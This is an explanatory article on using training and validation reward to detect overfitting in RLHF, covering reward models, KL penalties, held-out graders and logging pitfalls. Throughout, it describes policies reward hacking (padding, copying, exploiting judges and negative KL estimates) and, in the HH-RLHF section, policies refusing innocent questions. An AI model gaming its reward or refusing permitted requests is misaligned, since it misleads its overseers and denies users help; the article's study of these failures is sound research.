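# Training reward and validation reward as a test of overfitting in preference-based alignment training

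## How preference-based training produces a reward, and what overfitting means there

Preference-based training is a stage of language model development that comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better, turn those judgments into a numerical reward, and adjust the model so that its answers receive higher rewards. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

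During such a run, developers can track the training reward, which is the mean score on prompts in the training set, and the validation reward, which is the mean score on prompts kept out of it. In other areas of machine learning, a widening gap between training and validation curves usually indicates overfitting, meaning that the model has improved on its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones. How well this interpretation applies to preference-based training depends on where the reward comes from.

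### From one comparison to a score

PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models, includes a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses this pair as its running example. The preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities the rater cared about.

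Developers gather tens of thousands of such comparisons or more, and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. The standard way to connect scores to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

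Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.4 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to lower the average of −log P over the raters' choices. Here the rater picked the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss for this pair is 0.31. If the rater had picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and fitting would have raised the Zuma answer's score relative to the Ramaphosa answer's.

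The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. It would give the same 73% for scores of 101.4 and 100.4, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers fix it by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A reward of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same reward model.

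The predicted percentages can be quite good. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared predicted preferences with actual ones. The two matched closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. However, accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. This is a problem because the next step trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

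### Raising the score

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, which defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. At each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of training prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then uses these scores, rather than correct answers, to change the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

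Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy into very strange text. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally the policy's starting point. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy shifts probability toward responses that the reference model would rarely give.

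A toy case shows what β does. Suppose a policy can give only the two answers about South Africa and starts by giving each half the time. The exact solution of the penalized problem, as stated by Liu and colleagues, multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, the policy ends up giving the better answer 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, and the divergence is 0.69, close to the maximum for a policy that starts with an even choice between two answers.

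*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) added the KL penalty to an early version of this pipeline to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. How much protection it gives is less clear. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges and found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. This suggests that the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. KL divergence is still a useful measure of that distance.

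In one common variation, a second language model assigns the reward using a written rubric. For some tasks, a program can assign it instead, for instance by running tests on code. Here, "grader" means whatever assigns the reward. Another common variation, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs, with a reward implicit in the policy's probabilities.

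### Training, validation and test sets

Comparing training and validation curves is a practice from supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or a person's summary of a post. Developers split this data into three parts. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set, and use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set for a final measurement, because the version that scored best on the validation set probably did so partly by luck.

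Ziegler and colleagues used a validation set this way for their supervised baseline models. For one dataset of Reddit posts, they set aside 30,000 examples, tried eight learning rates and several settings of dropout (a technique against overfitting), and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. When a model overfits in such an experiment, the training loss typically keeps falling while the validation loss flattens and then rises. Comparing the two losses is informative because both sets come from the same source and use the same measure of error, so the main difference is that the model trained on only one of them.

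Validation loss can show overfitting while a model's answers are still improving. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-stage recipe of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard one. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate answers written by labelers, and its validation loss showed overfitting after one pass through the data. The team trained for 16 passes anyway because further training improved both the reward-model score and human ratings. The loss measured how well the model predicted the labelers' exact words, but a good answer can use different words.

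### Two differences from supervised learning

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF is more than supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy samples from its own current distribution and receives a learned reward. Both differences weaken the analogy between the two methods.

A policy trained with RLHF can overfit to its training prompts, but less directly than a supervised model, which can memorize the answer stored with each training example. RLHF prompts have no stored answers. The policy samples its own responses and can learn that certain responses scored well on certain prompts. If it sees the same prompts many times, it may learn this in ways that don't help on other prompts.

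A supervised validation set stays fixed, but in RLHF only the prompts do. The responses change as training proceeds and drift away from the text on which developers trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues expected this and kept collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training. On the Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a positive tone, the new comparisons made no clear difference.

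The other half concerns the reward, which comes from a model that is itself fitted to limited data and can overfit too. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, giving up to 36 comparisons each time. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several comparisons. Grouping all the comparisons for a prompt into one update stopped the overfitting. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that reward models are usually trained for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

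Even a well-fitted reward model only approximates labelers' preferences. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 70% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But most of the comparisons came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. High accuracy on those responses is weak evidence that the reward model will be accurate on the responses a policy produces after thousands of updates meant to raise the reward model's score.

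So a held-out prompt is new to the policy, but the grader that scores the response is the same one, with the same errors.

### Overfitting, over-optimization and reward hacking

Lambert distinguishes two failures that can follow. In overfitting, gains on the training data do not carry over to new data from the same source. The measure is sound, but the model fails on new examples, like a student who memorizes the answers to last year's exam and then fails this year's.

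In over-optimization, the policy gets better at earning the reward on both new and old prompts, but the reward is only a proxy for quality, and past some point quality stops rising or falls. If a teacher gives higher marks to longer essays, students at first write fuller arguments and their essays improve, but later they pad. A new essay question would not expose the padding, because padding earns marks on every question. In *Lecture 9* of the accompanying course, Lambert likewise says that the reward model's score also rises on the validation set, and that the problem lies in the measurement rather than in generalization.

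Stiennon and colleagues observed the decline directly by training a series of policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asking labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

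The usual mechanism is reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation and safety of language models, defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts in it, without improving the intended outcome. The padding in the essays is an example. Reward models can have the same weakness as the teacher. When labelers improved summaries by making them shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76% of the time. The fault can also lie with the people who supply the labels. The summarization policies of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers liked the results. The researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. They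 also pointed out that labelers may have been following their instructions, which penalized inaccuracy but not copying.

Published work uses "overfitting", "over-optimization" and "reward hacking" inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues write "overfits" in the caption of their graph of over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats over-optimization and reward hacking as synonyms. It is more useful to treat over-optimization as the outcome and reward hacking as a way of reaching it.

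Lambert's distinction holds for the policy, but it is less clear once we consider the reward model. A reward model makes errors partly because it was trained on too few comparisons, and failing on cases outside the training data is a generalization problem, though in the reward model rather than the policy. Aouad and colleagues find, in their analysis and experiments, that the improvement a policy can achieve grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how much KL divergence the policy is allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so roughly doubles how far the policy can usefully diverge. More comparisons of the same kind therefore help, though slowly, which they would not do if over-optimization came purely from measuring the wrong thing. So it is not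 simply a mistake to call it overfitting when a policy exploits the quirks of one particular reward model.

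## Choosing what to hold out

The reward in a preference-based run depends on the prompts, the policy's responses, and the grader, which is often trained on preference comparisons. Because the responses change during training, developers can hold out only the prompts, the comparisons, or the grader. Each choice exposes a different kind of failure.

### Prompts, comparisons or graders

Holding out prompts takes the fewest resources. Developers set aside a few hundred or a few thousand, sample the policy's answers to them at intervals, and score the answers with the training grader. The prompts need no human labels, so the method requires only some extra computation and a slightly smaller training set. If the policy has learned responses that work only on its training prompts, its validation reward will lag behind its training reward. This comparison doesn't reveal the grader's errors, because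 the same grader scores both sets.

Holding out comparisons means training a second reward model on preference data not used to train the first, and using the second only for evaluation. Anthropic did this with a 50:50 split. Splitting leaves each reward model with less data, and buying more is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about $1 to more than $10, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. A second reward model can reveal errors that the first one picked up from its sample of comparisons, but not a preference common to the whole dataset. If raters in both halves favored long answers, both reward models will give long answers higher scores. Reward models can also share errors that come from pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended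 to overrate the same responses.

Holding out the grader means evaluating responses with human judges or a model of different origin. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model for their main evaluation, but trained it on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. They suspected that the larger and smaller models' errors might be correlated, so they also asked PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, to pick the better response.

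In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) held out the grader more strictly. They trained policies on medical and science questions with one AI judge, then had a panel of three stronger models from different companies grade the same responses against the same rubrics. Only the judge changed, so any difference in score came from the judge. Stronger judges are too expensive to use at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an evaluation judge that cost 20 times as much as their training judge, and they ran it only once every 20 steps.

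*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a stark disagreement between reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Policies trained to put harmlessness first refused to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalized them. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct. So a held-out reward model exposes an error only if the evaluation prompts give the policy a chance to make it.

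A stronger grader is also an imperfect measure of quality. The graders on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 against human experts, which is about how well human graders agree with one another. The scores are macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to the criteria a response meets and those it misses. The panel also used the training rubric, so it could miss whatever the rubric left out. The same kind of judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they compared responses without one.

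People can serve as held-out graders too. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. Using new labelers is slow and expensive, and they can still miss the same problems as the old ones, especially if they work from the same instructions.

| Held out | Main cost | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Extra sampling and scoring | Gains that depend on having practiced on the training prompts | Grader errors that recur on new prompts |
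| Comparisons | Less data per reward model, or new labels | Errors from one particular sample of comparisons | Rater biases and pretraining flaws common to both reward models |
| Grader | A stronger judge, or people | Errors peculiar to the training grader | Errors common to both graders, including gaps in a common rubric |

### The three-gap identity

One equation connects these choices. Let T be the training reward and V the validation reward. Let H be the held-out grader's mean score on the same responses that produced V, and let Q be the true quality of those responses, on the measure that developers actually care about. Nobody observes Q directly. Then

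T − Q = (T − V) + (V − H) + (H − Q)

V and H cancel on the right, so the equation holds for any numbers. T − V is the prompt gap, V − H is the grader gap, and H − Q is the held-out grader's error. Holding out prompts measures the prompt gap. Holding out comparisons or the grader measures a grader gap, with a different H in each case. None of these choices measures H − Q, although a better held-out grader makes it smaller.

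Suppose training raises T by 2.0, V by 1.8 and Q by only 0.9, so the training reward overstates the improvement by 1.1. A second reward model with much the same biases as the first might measure a gain of 1.7. The prompt gap is then 0.2, the grader gap is 0.1, and the remaining 0.8 is undetected error. A more independent judge might measure a gain of 1.0 on the same responses, which would make the grader gap 0.8 and the undetected error 0.1. The policy is the same in both cases, but in the second the developers know about the problem. A small grader gap is therefore reassuring only if there is some reason to trust the held-out grader. The terms can also be negative. If the held-out grader is overly harsh, the undetected error is negative, and a grader gap can appear even when the training grader was right.

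Yang and colleagues' results show how large these terms can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, with rubric scores from 0 to 100. The mean training reward over the last 200 of 600 steps was 94.8. On 368 prompts not in the training data, the training judge gave an average of 87.6, and the stronger judge gave the same responses 50.4. The average therefore fell about 7 points with the new prompts and another 37 with the stronger judge.

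Even the 7-point gap combines the effect of new prompts with the effect of different rubrics, because the new prompts came from a benchmark with its own rubrics. In the medical version of the experiment, which used a deliberately difficult benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the gap was almost 30 points. Much of that may reflect harder questions and stricter criteria. Measuring overfitting to the training prompts requires validation prompts from the same source.

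### Putting the scores on one scale

The identity requires all four quantities to be on the same scale, but raw reward model scores are not. Their zero point is arbitrary and, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, can differ between prompts. Raters only compare two answers to the same prompt, so if r(x, y) fits their choices, r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well for any function C of the prompt.

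This can produce a gap between training and validation reward without any overfitting. For example, a reward model might give about 3 to any answer to a coding question and about 0 to any answer to a cooking question, and training might raise every score by 1. If coding makes up 60% of the training prompts and 50% of the validation prompts, the training reward ends at 2.8 and the validation reward at 2.5. The gap of 0.3 existed before training started. A random split makes a large imbalance unlikely, but a small validation set can still differ from the training set by this much. The problem is worse when comparing two reward models, since each has its own C(x).

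Shifting all the scores so that human-written answers average zero sets their overall level but doesn't remove differences between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a small penalty during reward model training, proportional to the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This penalty pulls the scores for every prompt toward a common center.

The simpler remedy is to use gains. The gain on a prompt is the score of the current policy's response minus the score of the starting model's response, both from the same grader. The subtraction cancels C(x), so the gain in the example above is 1.0 on both sets of prompts. The three-gap example used gains for this reason.

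Gains also remove any bias that an AI judge had from the beginning. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. A constant 10-point bias cancels out of the gain, but bias that grows as the policy learns to exploit the judge does not. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues look only at whether their two judges' curves diverge and don't interpret the size of the gap. They concede that this doesn't rule out a stronger judge whose own errors change as the policy changes, which means that H − Q in the identity can still change.

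Gains measured by different graders still need a common unit. Two well-calibrated reward models have one, since a given difference in score corresponds to the same chance of being preferred under either. But an overconfident reward model exaggerates score differences, and a rubric judge uses a different scale. In such cases, developers can convert the gains to win rates, which measure how often each grader scores the trained policy's response above the starting model's. Win rates don't show how much better a response is, and they flatten out near 100%, so they work best while the trained policy and the starting model are still fairly close.

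### How much a reward model's errors can grow

The identity locates the error but puts no limit on it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive such limits. They start from the quantity that an RLHF run actually computes, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, averaged over a limited number of prompts and responses. They compare it with the ideal version, which uses the true reward, the exact penalty, and every prompt and response weighted by its probability. The difference between the two is at most

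sampling error + reward shift error + KL clipping error

The sampling error comes from using a finite number of prompts and responses, and it shrinks as developers add more. The reward shift error is the difference between the learned and true rewards on the current policy's responses. It corresponds to V − Q, which combines the grader gap and the held-out grader's error.

The three-gap identity leaves out the KL penalty, so it has no term for the KL clipping error. For a few responses, the log ratio in the penalty can be extreme enough to destabilize training, so many implementations clip it to between −τ and τ for some threshold τ. If 5% of responses exceed the threshold by an average of 4, and β is 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.02. More data does not reduce this error, because training uses a slightly different penalty from the intended one.

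For reward shift, Tang and colleagues prove that

reward shift error ≤ C × √(mean squared reward error)

The squared error on the right is the reward model's average over its training distribution. The coverage coefficient C, which is unrelated to the C(x) above, measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. For each prompt and response, let w be the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the reward model's training distribution. C is the root mean square of w over the training distribution. It equals 1 if the two distributions match and rises as the policy concentrates on responses that are rare in the reward model's training data.

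The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The reward model's average error over the policy's responses equals the average of w times the error over the training distribution. That average is at most the root mean square of w, which is C, times the root mean square of the error, which is the square root in the formula.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root mean squared error is 0.1, then at coverage 1 the policy's average reward is within 0.1 of the truth. At coverage 10 the bound is 1.0, which is uninformative because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more. Coverage reaches 10 if, for example, the policy gives only responses from a group that made up 1% of the reward model's data. Then w is 100 for that 1% and 0 for everything else, so the mean of w² is 100 and its square root is 10.

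The worst case can occur if the reward model gives that 1% of responses a score of 1 when they deserve 0, and scores everything else perfectly. Its root mean squared error is then √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1, which seems small, but a policy that produces only those responses earns a perfect reward for worthless answers. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward this case because it raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates.

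The bound is of little use as a number to compute in practice. If the reward model was trained on the starting model's responses to the same prompts, C is at least e^(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 5 puts it above 12. Tang and colleagues also note that preference labels don't normally reveal the squared error, which depends on the true reward. But the formula explains why a reward model can do well on its own test set and badly in training, a risk that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also raises for public reward model benchmarks. The same formula applies to a held-out reward model trained on the other half of the comparisons. That model has the same coverage coefficient, so its error can grow along with the first model's.

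Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If these are 2 and 5, C is at most 10. Labels on more relevant prompts reduce the first coefficient, and labels on the current policy's responses reduce the second. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a testbed of arithmetic puzzles with a computable true reward, shows how much the prompts can matter. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, accuracy was 62.5% on training puzzles, 60% on new ones from the same source, and 10.5% on puzzles from a different distribution. Picking with the true reward was only slightly better on the first two sets but much better on the last. Testing on held-out prompts from the same source would therefore not have revealed the reward model's failure on the different distribution.

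Tang and colleagues' main theorem on sampling error assumes that the policy is fixed before anyone draws the evaluation prompts. Validation prompts meet this assumption unless developers also use them to pick a checkpoint, but training prompts don't, because they shaped the policy. A second theorem allows the policy to depend on the data, but adds a term for how strongly it does. That term is at most log M when developers choose among M checkpoints specified in advance, but it could be very large for a model with billions of parameters fitted to the prompts.

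Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) address the prompt gap in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the true reward is available and is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response. They also assume feature coverage, which means that the features of the training prompts come to span nearly everything a new prompt could present as more prompts are added. Under these conditions, the bound on the difference between the penalized reward on n training prompts and its expected value on new ones shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many prompts halve it. The argument relies on stability, meaning that swapping one training prompt for another barely changes the trained policy, so the policy can't depend much on any particular prompt.

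Their result for gradient ascent is more surprising because the guarantee strengthens with more training steps, whereas in standard analyses of this kind it weakens. If real runs behaved this way, longer training would not widen the prompt gap. However, Li and colleagues checked the predicted rates only in simulations with 24 and 32 feature dimensions, and they warn that the linear assumption could lead practitioners to underestimate alignment errors. Their analysis also takes the true reward as given, so the policy has no grader error to exploit. Their theory is about T − V for a policy that has learned from the prompts, while Tang and colleagues' reward shift bound is about V − Q.

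### Leakage between the splits

All of this assumes that the held-out material is new. Leakage usually makes the prompt gap look too small, because a policy that has memorized good responses to its training prompts can reuse them on nearly identical validation prompts.

Near-duplicates are common in real conversation data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to train a model that imitates users. Removing near-duplicates cut the English conversations by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336. Splitting the data before removing them would have left copies of the same conversations in both the training and held-out sets.

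A less obvious problem is overlap between training and test examples taken from the same conversation. Naous and colleagues turned 343,951 training conversations into more than a million examples, each consisting of one user turn and what came before it. They put all of a user's conversations in the same split. If they had split the examples at random, the model could have been trained on the end of a conversation and tested on its beginning. Splitting by user also keeps similar requests that one person makes every day from appearing in both training and test data. Ouyang and colleagues likewise split by user ID, after removing prompts that shared a long opening passage and limiting each user to 200 prompts.

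Researchers have to judge how aggressively to filter out training prompts that overlap with benchmarks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter that removes exact matches, along with prompts that share both a run of words and something specific, such as a quoted title or a named report. Filtering on word overlap alone would have flagged many unrelated writing tasks that use the same academic phrases. The filter removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, which may mean that the data were clean or that the filter missed paraphrases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data that can still point a model toward the answer.

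Leakage can also come from earlier stages of training. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on problems the model had already seen in earlier training, so that it had partly memorized the solutions without learning the reasoning. Checks for overlap with benchmarks don't catch this. A validation prompt that appeared in the supervised fine-tuning demonstrations is not new to the policy, even if it was never used in reinforcement learning.

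When developers reuse the prompts from the preference comparisons for reinforcement learning, both the policy and the reward model have been trained on the training prompts, and neither has been trained on the validation prompts. A gap between training and validation reward could then come from either model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this in their dialogue experiments by training the reward model on half of the dataset and the policy on the other half. Splitting the comparisons by prompt is a similar precaution for a second reward model. When labelers rank several responses to a prompt, each response appears in several comparisons, so a random split of comparisons would put the same responses in both halves.

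If the policy and the reward model were trained on overlapping prompts, developers can still separate the two explanations by scoring the policy on prompts that only the reward model was trained on. If the gain there matches the gain on the policy's training prompts, the gap comes from the reward model's training on the prompts. If it matches the gain on prompts new to both models, the policy has overfitted to its training prompts.

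## Measuring the two curves so that they can be compared

Even with a clean split, the training and validation rewards on a dashboard rarely measure the same thing. The software computes the training reward from the prompts and responses used in each training step, and the validation reward in a separate evaluation, often with different settings. These differences can create a gap between the two rewards when the policy has not overfitted, or hide one when it has.

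### What the logs record

OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that trains one of the company's reasoning models against a grader the customer defines. The service logs the average training reward over the responses in each step. OpenAI warns that these values are not directly comparable between steps, because each step uses different prompts. The validation reward covers the whole validation set each time, so it is steadier.

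Other software splits the reward into parts. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation of PPO, lists the raw score, the KL penalty and the difference between them as separate metrics. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* covers group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. This trainer applies the KL penalty in the training loss, so the logged reward doesn't include it, and the default settings leave the penalty out.

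| Logged name | Software | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `train_reward_mean` | OpenAI | Mean reward of the current step's responses |
| `valid_reward_mean` | OpenAI | Mean reward over the full validation set |
| `objective/scores` | Hugging Face, PPO | Mean score from the grader |
| `objective/non_score_reward` | Hugging Face, PPO | KL penalty, β times the KL estimate |
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | Hugging Face, PPO | Score minus KL penalty |
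| `reward` | Hugging Face, GRPO | Weighted sum of all reward functions, without a KL penalty |

Developers often smooth the noisy training curve with a moving average, but this mixes scores from many versions of the policy. If the reward rises by 0.001 per step, an average over the last 100 steps is about 0.05 below the current policy's training reward. A validation score from the current policy will then look about 0.05 better than the smoothed training reward.

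During the first pass through the training data, the policy answers each prompt before training on it, so the prompts are still new to the policy. The logged training reward is therefore effectively a validation reward, and it can't be used to detect overfitting to the prompts until the second pass begins. A run that makes only one pass could overfit without any sign of it in the log.

### Gaps that come from the measurement

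Filtering out easy prompts can lower the logged training reward even when the policy hasn't changed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems with a recipe called ScaleRL, which removes a prompt from later passes once the policy has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time. Suppose that, for both the training and validation prompts, the policy is right 95% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the other half. Both rewards average 70%. After the easy half drops out of training, the training reward falls to 45% while the validation reward stays at 70%. Overfitting would then have to exceed 25 points before the training curve rose above the validation curve.

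ScaleRL also ignores prompts whose responses all receive the same reward, because GRPO-style methods can't learn from them. If the log averages only the remaining prompts, the logged mean can be higher or lower than the true mean. Early in training, the policy might fail completely on 40% of prompts, succeed completely on 10%, and average 50% on the rest. The true mean is then 35%, but the filtered mean is 50%. If the policy later fails completely on 10% and succeeds completely on 40%, and still averages 50% on the rest, the true mean rises to 65% while the filtered mean stays at 50%. Hugging Face's GRPO software logs the share of prompts with identical rewards as `frac_reward_zero_std`, which helps to detect this problem.

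The training and validation curves can't be compared directly if only one includes the KL penalty. With β at 0.05 and a KL divergence of 15, the penalty is 0.75, so a policy with a raw score of 2.0 on training prompts has a logged reward of 1.25. If its raw validation score is 1.9, validation appears to be 0.65 ahead when it is actually 0.1 behind. The error can also have the opposite sign. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that some ways of generating text, such as forcing a minimum length, can make the estimated KL divergence negative. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the logged reward, and the policy can learn to exploit this instead of improving its answers.

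Other adjustments to the score matter for the same reason. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the PPO score of any response that does not end properly. If the amount is 1.0 and a tenth of responses run past the length limit, training reward drops by 0.1 relative to an evaluation without the deduction. The units can also differ. Khatri and colleagues gave correct answers a training reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, but measured validation as the percentage correct. A 60% success rate would therefore appear as an average training reward of 0.2.

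Temperature is probably the easiest difference to overlook. It controls how randomly the policy picks each token (a word or part of a word). At 1, the policy samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token. verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, defaults to 1 for training and 0 for validation, according to its settings guide, *Config Explanation*.

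Suppose a task has one-word answers. On 80% of prompts, the policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. On the other 20%, it gives the right answer 0.3 and favors a wrong one. It is right 54% of the time at temperature 1 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 80% of the time at temperature 0. If training only makes the policy more certain of the answers it already favors, the training reward, measured at temperature 1, climbs from 0.54 to 0.80, while the validation reward, measured at temperature 0, stays at 0.80. The policy would do equally well on both sets of prompts if the temperatures matched, but the two curves show the standard pattern of overfitting. Comparing gains doesn't help, because the mismatch affects them too.

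### Scoring both sets in the same way

Developers can make the two curves comparable by measuring training reward separately instead of using the logged values. Before the run, they draw a random sample of training prompts and keep it fixed. At intervals, they save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy at that point, and use it to answer both the sampled training prompts and the validation prompts. They use the same temperature, length limit and number of responses per prompt for both sets, score all the responses with the same version of the grader, and compare the raw scores.

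The sampled training prompts stay on the list even if the training software later stops using them. During the first pass through the training data, only prompts that the policy has already trained on should count toward the training curve. If the starting model is also scored on both sets, the gains in reward can be compared.

verl's best-practice advice is to validate at a temperature above 0, because a policy at temperature 0 can get stuck repeating its reasoning. Using the training temperature follows that advice and keeps the comparison fair. If users will get the model at a different temperature, developers can run a second evaluation at that temperature, again on both the training and validation sets.

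Keeping the grader fixed is harder when it is a commercial model. The grader in OpenAI's example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which OpenAI plans to shut down on January 14, 2027. A team that had saved only the scores could not extend its curves after that date, but a team that had also saved the responses could rescore them all with a replacement grader.

### The example log in OpenAI's guide

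OpenAI's guide includes the log of one step from a real training job, which shows how little we can learn from a single pair of rewards. At step 10 of 20, the training reward was 0.42 and the validation reward was 0.675. The validation reward was about 0.25 higher, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

Dividing the total token count by the mean per response gives the number of responses graded, which the log doesn't list. The grader read 120,741 tokens for the training responses, at an average of 241 each, so it graded 501 of them. For validation it read 4,820 tokens, also at an average of 241, so it graded only 20.

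Part of the gap probably comes from how the software treated ungraded responses. The grader's average for training was 0.447, or 224 points over 501 responses. The headline figure of 0.4216 equals 215 divided by 510. The average response length in the log also fits a total of 510 responses, though the reasoning token counts cover only the 501 graded ones. The numbers fit exactly if nine responses went ungraded and the software gave each a reward of −1, but the guide doesn't confirm this. Without those nine, the gap is 0.23.

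The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if developers drew a new sample of the same size. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.675, their standard deviation can't be much above 0.47, so the standard error for 20 scores is at most about 0.47/√20, or 0.10. This gives a rough 95% range of 0.47 to 0.88 for the validation reward. The range would be narrower if the scores were less spread out, and it could be wider if the 20 responses came from fewer than 20 prompts.

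A gap of 0.23 is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. The training prompts in that step may have been harder, because the model used an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning on them and 1,949 on the validation prompts. Different sampling settings could also explain that difference. Easier validation prompts could hide overfitting. If they raised the reward by 0.30, a policy that had overfitted by 0.07 would produce the same gap of 0.23. The starting model's scores on both sets of prompts would help to separate these explanations.

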